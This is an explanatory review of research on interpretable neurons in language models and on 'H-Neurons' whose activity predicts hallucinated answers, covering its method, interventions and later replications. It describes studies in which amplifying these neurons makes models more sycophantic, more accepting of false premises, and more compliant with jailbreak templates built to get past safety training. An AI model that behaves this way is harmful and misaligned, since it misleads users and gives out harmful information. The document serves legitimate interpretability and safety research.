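A graph without error nodes is of little use unless people can tell what its neurons do. Cammarata argues that most neurons can be interpreted. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

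The measurement $u$ can be negative, so a gated neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two directions as separate units, called poles, which makes it easier for each unit to have a single function.

The estimate covers mostly strong activations, and it changes when the auditor includes weaker ones. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations also include other voyages and steam engines. The tools also mistakenly reported unrelated functions for this neuron because they used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on any single score.

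The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out on the blog thezvi, and they come from different models, so they shouldn't be read as a rise from one to the other. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the old model, GPT-2 XL, have one main meaning. This suggests that better tools and a different standard account for much of the change, and newer models for some of the rest.

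Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. He proposes "recursive generalization" instead, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

Superposition predicts that a smaller network should mix more unrelated concepts, which can be tested in image models. Cammarata trained improved versions of an early image model, InceptionV1, across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but remained readable. This is evidence against superposition in that family of models, but it may not carry over to language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts.

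### What counts as one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda also objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

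The best-known example shows how hard it is to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers long took as proof of polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. The V-shape explanation is good because it predicts how the neuron will respond to new images. An explanation like "things related to do-it-yourself or spelled with 'iy'" is less satisfying, because knowing one half would not help anyone guess the other.

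A stricter definition would require a short description that predicts when the neuron is active. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tried this by having AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

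However, random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "sum ends in 5" would probably separate addition problems from random text even if the unit really responded to "6 plus 9". In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, using only the description. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be restored. By that measure, the descriptions capture most of what strong activations do but still miss a good part of it.

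Tigges and colleagues also studied what a neuron's activation does, rather than what activates it. They traced which other neurons drive it and which ones its output affects, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. But they concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "tornado" mode.

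### What the neuron adds to the output

Two weeks later, in November 2026, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which changed the question in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron make it look like a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible, even though its effect on the output is the same in both cases. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

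Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three standard objections to using neurons as the unit of analysis. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that layers represent concepts differently, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third is that models spread facts over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

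The 1% figure describes individual cases rather than whole neurons, so a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. This matters less for an attribution graph, which covers only one prompt, than for a map of the whole model. But researchers must check that a neuron's label fits each new prompt before reusing it, as they already must with transcoder features.

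### Do weak activations matter?

Some neurons can be interpreted, but mainly when they are strongly active. If the model also relies on their weak activations, descriptions of these neurons leave out part of the computation.

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the strongest 3% of its activations in each direction. These results fit with the small circuits that Arora's team found and suggest that researchers can ignore most neurons on any given token.

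But an average over ordinary text could hide serious damage to a few rare predictions. Bushnaq warned about autoencoders that when the loss is already low, a small increase can undo much of what additional training achieved, and the same applies here. Weak activations may also matter in hallucination. In Claude's wrong answer about Karpathy's papers, weakly active "known answer" features were apparently enough to prevent a refusal. If neurons play a similar part, a method that discards weak activations could discard the cause of the error, though none of these studies tested this.

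### From readable neurons to readable circuits

Even if every neuron had a clear label, a circuit might still be too complicated to understand. When Arora's team added edges to their grammar circuits for choosing between "like" and "likes", they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so their later system, ADAG, clusters the neurons automatically.

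Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their understanding is complete. In the article's example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with one for socks, which the two neurons' labels would not reveal. Cammarata, by contrast, expects each explained neuron to narrow down the possible roles of its neighbors and make the rest easier to explain. So far, researchers have convincing examples of individual neurons and small circuits, but nothing close to a complete account of a large model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor*, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

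Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced attribution graphs, no longer treats such a complete account as its main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted over the past year toward work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for problems that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

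Neurons can be useful for monitoring even if nobody understands the circuits they belong to. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training on labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The work on H-Neurons also uses individual neurons as detectors, but selects them by training a classifier on correct and hallucinated answers.

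## Which neurons predict that an answer is hallucinated?

A classifier trained on a model's right and wrong answers can pick out a few dozen neurons whose activity helps predict whether a new answer is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *H-Neurons* for six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The selected neurons, which they called hallucination-associated neurons or H-Neurons, made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons. Changing their activations affected how readily a model went along with a false premise, a misleading text, a doubtful user or a harmful request.

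The method selects neurons because they predict an outcome. It does not trace a circuit, so it does not show what activates those neurons or which later neurons they affect. Separate interventions then tested what the selected neurons do.

### Answers that are always right or always wrong

The training data come from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times, sampling tokens with enough randomness for the answers to vary. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, and dropped questions the model declined to answer. This left 1,000 questions of each kind per model.

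The filter removes answers that were right or wrong by chance. If a model usually gets a question right, one wrong answer may reflect the random choice of tokens more than the model's knowledge.

But the filter doesn't require the ten wrong answers to agree. It counts a model as hallucinating whether it names the same wrong city every time, which suggests it learned something false, or ten different cities, which suggests it is guessing. The two groups of questions also probably differ in difficulty. Questions that a model always gets right tend to be about well-known subjects, so a classifier could do well by detecting how familiar the subject is, without detecting anything about the answer.

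Most words in a response contain no factual claim. In "The answer is Lake Victoria", only the last two words can be wrong. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mark the tokens that contain the answer and treated them separately from the rest of the response.

### CETT, a score for one neuron's contribution

A neuron with a high activation can still contribute little, because the vector it adds to the residual stream may be short. Gao and colleagues therefore used a score called CETT, which compares the length of the neuron's contribution with that of the whole MLP layer's output.

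*ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", as part of an effort to make models faster by skipping neurons that contribute little. CETT is the length of the sum of the weak neurons' output vectors in a layer, divided by the length of the layer's full output. In Llama 2 7B, skipping the weakest 70% of neurons gave a CETT of about 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by only about 1%.

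The H-Neurons study applies the same ratio to one neuron at a time. If neuron $j$ has activation $z_{j,t}$ at token $t$ and output vector $w_j$, and the layer's output is $h_t$, then

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\;\lVert w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

For example, a neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 to a layer output of length 6 has a CETT of 0.3 / 6 = 0.05.

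The score does not depend on the sign of the activation, so it is the same whether a gated neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, although adding and subtracting can have different functions. A neuron's score can also rise without any change in the neuron if the other neurons in the layer start to cancel each other and the total output shrinks.

CETT only measures how large a neuron's contribution is within its own layer, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of causal efficacy. A large contribution may not affect later layers. The scores that Arora and colleagues use to find neuron circuits do account for a neuron's effect on the final output.

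For each response, the researchers averaged a neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. A model processes an answer token only after choosing it, so a neuron's activity at that token can influence later tokens but not the choice of that token. If the answer is a single token, the first average reflects how the model processes an answer it has already given. This doesn't matter for detecting hallucinations, but it is one more reason not to conclude that the selected neurons cause them.

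### How the classifier picks a few neurons

Each of the 2,000 responses has two lists of scores, one for the answer tokens and one for the other tokens, making 4,000 lists. Each list has one score per neuron, or 348,160 scores for Gemma-3-4B, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026).

Only the 1,000 lists for hallucinated answer tokens get the label 1. The other 3,000, which cover correct answer tokens and the remaining tokens of all responses, get the label 0. With this labelling, a neuron that is active for any factual answer doesn't help the classifier, and neither does one that is active throughout a wrong response, including "The answer is". (One formula in the paper gives correct answers the label 1, but the paper's description and the published code both make hallucinated answers the positive class.)

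The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's score $x_j$ by a learned weight $\theta_j$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^{\top}x}}$$

Suppose only two neurons have nonzero weights, 40 for neuron A and −30 for neuron B. If their scores are 0.05 and 0.02, the sum is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the predicted probability of a hallucination is 80%. If A's score falls to 0.01, the sum is −0.2 and the probability is 45%. A is an H-Neuron because its weight is positive, so a higher score raises the predicted probability. The classifier also uses B, but B is not an H-Neuron because its weight is negative.

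With far more neurons than examples, ordinary logistic regression could fit the training data perfectly by giving small weights to a huge number of neurons. The researchers prevent this by adding an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all weights, to the usual loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \log \Pr(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows by $\lambda$ for each unit of weight, even when the weight is close to zero. A neuron's weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless a nonzero weight improves the predictions by more than the penalty it adds. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it barely penalizes very small weights and leaves nearly every neuron with a nonzero weight.

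The L1 penalty also affects *which* neurons the classifier selects. Suppose two neurons always have the same score and their weights must add up to 2. The L1 penalty is the same whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, so including both neurons doesn't reduce it. The L2 penalty is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so splitting the weight does reduce it. When several neurons carry similar information, a classifier with an L1 penalty tends to select one of them more or less arbitrarily. A neuron missing from the list may therefore be nearly as informative as one on it. Cavus and colleagues later found that most of the neurons selected in their own re-test had such close substitutes.

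Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and chose the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. They included TriviaQA performance to exclude neurons that the model needs for general language processing. This selection method is part of the reason a model still works without its H-Neurons.

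In Gemma-3-4B, about 0.01% of the neurons, or roughly 35, have positive weights in the classifier. The researchers accepted a slightly less accurate classifier to get a set of neurons small enough to study. According to the instructions for the study's code, an L2 penalty usually makes detection 1% to 3% more accurate, and comparing only correct and hallucinated answer tokens is recommended if accuracy is all that matters.

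### How well the neurons detect wrong answers

The tests were harder than the training. The models answered each question only once, so the data included answers that would have come out differently on another attempt. The classifier's input came only from the answer tokens. Besides TriviaQA, the researchers used questions that people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and a set of questions about things that don't exist. They did not retrain the classifier for the new datasets.

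Across the six models and four datasets, classifiers based on H-Neurons generally did better than classifiers based on equally many randomly chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues put the original accuracy gaps for one family of models at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. The gap was as large for biomedical questions as for trivia, even though the classifier was not trained on any biomedical questions.

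The H-Neurons failed most clearly on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about invented things. They classified 43.1% of these answers correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, while the random neurons classified 50.6% correctly.

The training data may explain this. When a question is about something that doesn't exist, the right response is to say so or to decline. But the filter had removed refusals, so the classifier had learned to separate wrong answers from right ones, which is a different task from separating invented answers from admissions of ignorance. The H-Neurons of other models worked better for the second task, which suggests that the two can overlap, but in Llama-3.1-8B they apparently did not. This exception is important because inventing an answer about something that doesn't exist is one of the clearest cases of hallucination.

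The comparison with random neurons is fairly easy to pass. The researchers searched all the neurons to find the H-Neurons, so a random set of the same size should do worse. The result shows that the search found a pattern that holds for new questions, but it doesn't show that the information is confined to these neurons. One could test that by removing the H-Neurons, training a new classifier on the rest and measuring how much accuracy is lost, or by enlarging the random set until it predicts equally well.

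### Turning the neurons up and down

To test whether the H-Neurons affect behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves their activations unchanged and 3 triples them.

The paper shows that scaling a neuron's activation changes its CETT by almost the same factor. Tripling the activation of a neuron with a CETT of 0.01 triples the length of its contribution but changes the length of the layer's output by at most 2%, so its new CETT is between 0.029 and 0.031. The intervention therefore changes each neuron's share of its layer's output smoothly. The model's behavior may not change smoothly, because the contribution still has to pass through all the later layers.

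The researchers suspected that H-Neurons promote what they call over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a prompt at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. They tested this with four benchmarks and defined a compliance rate for each:

| Benchmark | What the prompt contains | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise | Answering without correcting the premise |
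| FaithEval | A text with fabricated information and a question about it | Giving the answer that the text supports |
| Sycophancy | A challenge to the model's first answer | Changing a correct answer to a wrong one |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a template designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

In the sycophancy test, the user replies to the first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and later asks for a final answer. The questions, which include mathematics problems, come from five existing benchmarks. The jailbreak test uses 390 requests from 13 areas. GPT-4o judges the responses to FalseQA and the jailbreak prompts, and a program compares the FaithEval answers with the answer key.

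Compliance rates generally rose on all four benchmarks when the researchers amplified the neurons and fell when they suppressed them, but the changes can be modest. In *Current results*, an independent re-run on Gemma-3-4B, tripling the activations raised compliance with misleading texts by 4.5 percentage points, and 86% of the responses did not switch between compliance and non-compliance at any strength.

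In several models, compliance fluctuated or temporarily fell at intermediate strengths instead of rising steadily. In the sycophancy test, amplifying the neurons in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, first raised compliance and then lowered it. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's internal state outside its normal range.

This is plausible, but damage to the model could also explain some of the increases. A damaged model may make more mistakes, and the sycophancy test counts any change from a correct answer to a wrong one as compliance, whatever the reason. The rate also covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so if changing the neurons affects those first answers too, each intervention strength is tested on a somewhat different set of questions. The jailbreak results are harder to explain by damage, since a harmful answer usually has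 to be coherent to count.

Scaling an equal number of random neurons by the same factors is a good way to rule out general damage. The study compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection, but its intervention procedure compares only different scaling strengths for the same H-Neurons. Later studies, including *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), added random neurons to the interventions, with mixed results that the next section covers.

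### From wrong answers to over-compliance

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode a general disposition to comply with the user. On this view, a model hallucinates because answering a question is a way of complying, so it answers even when it lacks the necessary knowledge. The same disposition would lead it to accept a false premise or give in to pushback.

The main argument for this is that one small set of neurons affected four different behaviors. The researchers selected the neurons using trivia questions, with no false premises, misleading texts, pushback or harmful requests. If the neurons only represented something like "this fact is obscure", it would be odd for them to make a model more willing to follow harmful instructions.

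However, the data used to select the neurons did not contrast complying with not complying. The model answered every question in the training data, and a right answer satisfies the user at least as well as a wrong one. Training the classifier therefore did not directly select for compliance neurons. It may have selected them anyway because a model relies more on a general tendency to answer when it has no fact to retrieve, but nobody has shown this, so the evidence for over-compliance comes entirely from the interventions.

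The intervention results could have other explanations. Amplifying the neurons might, for example, make a model rely less on its own knowledge and more on the text it is given. It would then accept false premises, repeat misleading texts and give in to a doubtful user, even if its tendency to please were no stronger. This explanation fits the jailbreak results less well, but those might have a separate cause, since a few dozen neurons need not share a single function. Testing the neurons individually or in groups would help distinguish these possibilities.

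None of the four benchmarks directly measures whether suppressing H-Neurons makes a model invent fewer answers to ordinary factual questions. FalseQA comes closest, but a model may answer a question with a false premise even when it can identify the premise as false. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) points out that the original study measured over-compliance, not factual accuracy, and reports that in its own tests, switching such neurons off barely changed the hallucination rate. The original researchers write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that any method would have to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

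In Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal circuit, "known answer" features suppress a default refusal. H-Neurons could play a similar part by helping a model answer when it should decline, but the H-Neurons study doesn't show what these neurons act on, and its models may not refuse by default at all. Finding out would require tracing the neurons' effects on a particular wrong answer.

### Do the neurons come from pretraining?

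All six models had gone through instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training could have created the H-Neurons, for instance by rewarding confident answers, so Gao and colleagues used two tests to check whether the neurons already existed in the base models, before instruction tuning.

The first test applied the classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models to the base models without retraining. Base models continue text and don't naturally answer questions, so the researchers added "Answer:" after each question and stopped the model at the end of the line. They measured AUROC instead of accuracy because instruction tuning can shift activations up or down overall, which makes the old cutoff between "hallucinated" and "correct" useless. AUROC depends only on whether hallucinated answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

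The classifiers did better than chance for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. For the Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86. These results are good evidence that the neurons' activity distinguished right from wrong answers before instruction tuning.

The second test measured how much instruction tuning had changed each neuron's weights. The researchers calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity between the weights before and after tuning. They did this separately for one of the two sets of input weights and for the output weights, then put both measures on a common scale and averaged them. They ranked all the neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). If H-Neurons were no different from other neurons, their average rank would be about 0.5.

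In Mistral-Small, the average rank was about 0.97, so instruction tuning had hardly changed its H-Neurons compared with its other neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58. The difference from 0.5 is statistically significant, but an average near 0.58 would mean that many H-Neurons changed more than the typical neuron did. The researchers had also decided that an even spread of ranks would support an origin in pretraining, so only unusually large changes could have counted against it. The measure also omits each neuron's gate weights, which help determine when the neuron is active.

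The classifier transfer test is the more convincing of the two, but it supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. They argue that the mechanism behind hallucination arises in pretraining, because predicting the next token rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. The test shows only that base models contain a signal of wrong answers. The researchers tested the neurons' effects on behavior only in instruction-tuned models, and it isn't obvious what over-compliance would mean in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.

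Instruction tuning could also leave a neuron's own weights alone and change what later layers do with its output. Something like this seems to have happened with the "unknown entity" features in Gemma 2. H-Neurons could likewise have existed before instruction tuning and gained a new effect from it. Scaling them in the base models and measuring how often these models continue a false premise or a misleading text would show whether the effect, like the signal, predates instruction tuning.

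## Do the hallucination neurons hold up under later tests?

Five follow-ups from 2026 repeated or extended the H-Neurons experiments. They agree that a classifier can detect wrong answers from neuron activity, at least on questions like those in its training data. They give much weaker evidence that the selected neurons are special. The results conflict on whether changing these neurons makes a model more truthful, partly because the researchers measured different things.

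### Detection works on short factual questions

The closest replication is Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, which found 38 H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models in the original study. On new questions, the classifier classified 76.5% of the answers correctly, close to the 76.9% that Gao and colleagues reported for this model.

In September, Cavus and colleagues published another replication with the same model, Gemma 3 4B, and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. For Gemma, the classifier's AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. MedGemma showed the same pattern with slightly lower scores. The original study removed refusals, but Cavus's team counted them as wrong answers, so their classifier may partly detect refusals.

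Classifiers trained on one of these datasets also worked on the others, though not equally well. The one trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, while the one trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of only 0.63 on trivia. The cutoff between "correct" and "hallucinated", which does not affect AUROC, transferred less well. With its original cutoff, the biomedical classifier did no better than guessing on trivia. Anyone using such a detector on new questions would need some labeled answers to set a new cutoff.

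Part of the neurons' signal may reflect response length rather than truth. *Progress — March 16–25*, a report from Nguyen's project, found that for 36 of the 38 neurons, scores averaged over whole responses reflected the length of the response more strongly than whether it was true. The classifier uses only the answer tokens, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it, since an obscure name can take more tokens than a familiar one.

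### Is every wrong answer a hallucination?

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, which Snehit Vaddi and Pujith Vaddi published in April, tests a much larger change in domain than the one from trivia to biomedicine. They asked each of five models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For every model and domain, they trained a classifier with an L1 penalty and tested it on all six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The table shows each domain's task, how well the classifiers worked within that domain, and how well those trained on general knowledge transferred to it.

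| Domain | Task | AUROC within domain | AUROC after training on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.86 | – |
| Law | Choose a court's holding from five options | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Finance | Sort financial text into three types of sentiment | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Science | Answer school questions with four options | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Morality | Make a yes-or-no moral judgment | 0.85 | 0.63 |
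| Code | Decide whether code has a security flaw | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. But many of the errors they studied are not hallucinations in the usual sense. A model that calls a sentence neutral when the annotators called it positive has misjudged the sentence in front of it without inventing a fact. The same goes for a wrong moral judgment or an overlooked security flaw. If any plausible falsehood counts as a hallucination, the word just means "error", and there was never much reason to expect one detector to catch every kind of error. The study does not check whether a classifier trained on trivia would detect an invented court case or revenue figure, which would be a fairer test of whether hallucinations in different fields have something in common.

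The answer format may explain some of the results too. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often in a yes-or-no task. Most of its errors will then be wrong "yes" answers, and a classifier could do well by detecting "yes" answers. If the model answers "no" too often in another task, the same classifier will do worse than chance. Several AUROC scores in the study were far below 0.5, the level expected by chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, for example, the classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi take such scores as evidence that a neuron can signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A bias toward one answer is a simpler explanation, though they didn't test it. Some of the test sets were also small, with 26 to 264 answers each.

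The best transfer was between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains rely on structured logical reasoning. Law and science are also the only two domains in which the model had to choose among four or five written options.

The score also differs from the original study's. The published formula multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector but, unlike the original CETT, doesn't divide the result by the length of the layer's output. If only the later layers' outputs were longer on legal questions than on trivia, their neurons would count for too much, and the classifier might transfer badly for a reason unrelated to hallucination. If every layer's output grew by the same factor, all the scores would too, so the ranking of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. The formula also keeps the sign of the activation,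 which the original discards. It's hard to say how much either change matters. *Readable but Not Controllable*, a medical study from June, found that normalized scores and raw activations gave almost the same AUROC, but its classifiers each used a single layer, so they didn't have to compare neurons across layers.

### Authors, titles and years

A citation is a good test case because it contains several facts that can be wrong independently. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 topics in computer science. They checked each part of each reference against OpenAlex, a database of academic works, and used web search for unclear cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93%.

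Authors were the hardest part of a reference to get right. Even the best of the nine models got them right in less than 14% of references when it had to list 15 at once. The citation style made no measurable difference.

The researchers then trained a separate probe for each part of a reference, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's residual stream at that part's tokens. Each probe detected errors in its own part with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92. On other parts, the AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.59, close to the chance level of 0.5, so a probe that detects wrong authors is almost useless for detecting wrong years.

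This is better evidence for separate signals than the comparison between trivia and sentiment, because every error here is a false statement about a publication. Still, the year probe was trained only on digits and the author probe only on names, so some of the difference may come from the tokens themselves. The probes transferred noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B, so how separate the signals are also depends on the model.

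### When a detector only recognizes the dataset

A detector can take a much cruder shortcut and score highly by recognizing which task an answer came from. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied RAGTruth in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. RAGTruth is a popular collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents for three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, but in only about half of its answers on the other two tasks.

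Labeling every answer in the first task a hallucination, and no others, gives an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that reads a model's internal states, scored between 0.73 and 0.75. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, where all of them performed close to chance. None of these detectors was built from H-Neurons, but a classifier that uses neurons could take the same shortcut of predicting hallucinations from the task.

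The medical study probably has this problem. It tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of medical questions. For each model, a simple probe on one layer, applied around the start of the answer, predicted whether the answer would be wrong. The AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, but they combine datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of the questions wrong in one exam dataset and less than 5% wrong in a dataset built automatically from research abstracts.

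The study's published counts are enough to calculate how well a rule would do if it knew only which dataset a question came from, and gave every answer in that dataset the same score:

| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC from knowing only the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 |

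For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe is barely better than the rule. The appendix results confirm the problem, since the probes for these two models score only about 0.55 to 0.61 within each of the two exam datasets. Llama's result is more convincing because its probe scores above 0.77 within both exam datasets, and probes trained on one and tested on the other reach AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.82.

### Why another run selects different neurons

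Even if a detector works well, its neurons may not be the ones that matter, because a classifier with an L1 penalty selects almost arbitrarily among neurons that carry similar information. With two such neurons, a small difference between samples can determine which one it selects.

Suppose the scores of neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In one sample of answers, A has a correlation of 0.50 with hallucination and B has one of 0.48. The arithmetic is easiest for linear regression, with all variables on a common scale and an L1 penalty of 0.2. On its own, A gets a weight equal to its correlation minus the penalty:

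$$w_A = 0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30$$

B can now help only with what A has not already explained:

$$0.48 - 0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.195$$

This is less than the penalty of 0.2, so B's weight stays at zero. Only A counts as a "hallucination neuron", although the two are almost interchangeable. In another sample, the two correlations might be swapped, giving B the weight of 0.30 and A zero. An L2 penalty of the same strength would give A about 0.27 and B about 0.19, so a new sample would change the weights only slightly.

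Cavus and colleagues found many such pairs in Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 neurons that their classifiers selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The selection also changed when the researchers drew new random samples from the same data. They measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either. For example, two sets of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. Average overlaps ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. When they used an L2 penalty and took the same number of top neurons, these included at most a quarter of the original selection.

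The number of neurons is just as unstable. In Nguyen's replication, a weaker penalty increased the number of H-Neurons from 38 to 219 and the accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%. The neuron with the largest weight, 1.65 times that of the runner-up, had an AUROC of only 0.59 when used alone, while the best single neuron had one of 0.70. A stronger penalty removed the top-weighted neuron from the classifier, which was still right 69.5% of the time. A claim like "fewer than 0.1% of neurons predict hallucination" therefore depends partly on the choice of penalty.

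However, some runs overlap more than chance would predict. Cavus's classifiers for trivia and biomedical questions selected four of the same neurons from 348,160 candidates. Two random selections of the same size would almost never share even one. But no neuron was selected for all three datasets.

In their citation study, Chen and colleagues tried to make the selection more stable by combining the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, repeating the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and keeping only neurons selected in more than 60% of them. The number of neurons left ranged from 30 for DOIs (document identifiers) to 224 for titles. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed. The method makes it unlikely that a neuron is selected by luck, but it can also exclude good ones. If it picks neuron A in half of the samples and neuron B in the other half, neither reaches 60%.

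The medical study suggests that the signal is spread even more widely. Its selected neurons beat random ones only in groups of fewer than about 50, and random groups of 300 or more did nearly as well as selected ones. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, this may show only that many neurons carry information about which dataset a question comes from. In Llama, 500 random neurons from one layer had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best selection. Both are far above the score expected from knowing the dataset alone, so at least in Llama, almost any few hundred neurons in the layer carry information about wrong answers.

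This matters for explaining or preventing hallucinations, but not much for detecting them. If later layers read the same information from both A and B, switching off A may change very little.

### Switching the neurons off

The follow-up studies added a comparison with random neurons, which the original interventions lacked. The table shows the effects of switching off the selected neurons or an equal number of random ones.

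| Study | Measure | No change | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Progress — March 16–25* | Agreement with a misleading text | 66.0% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy on trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
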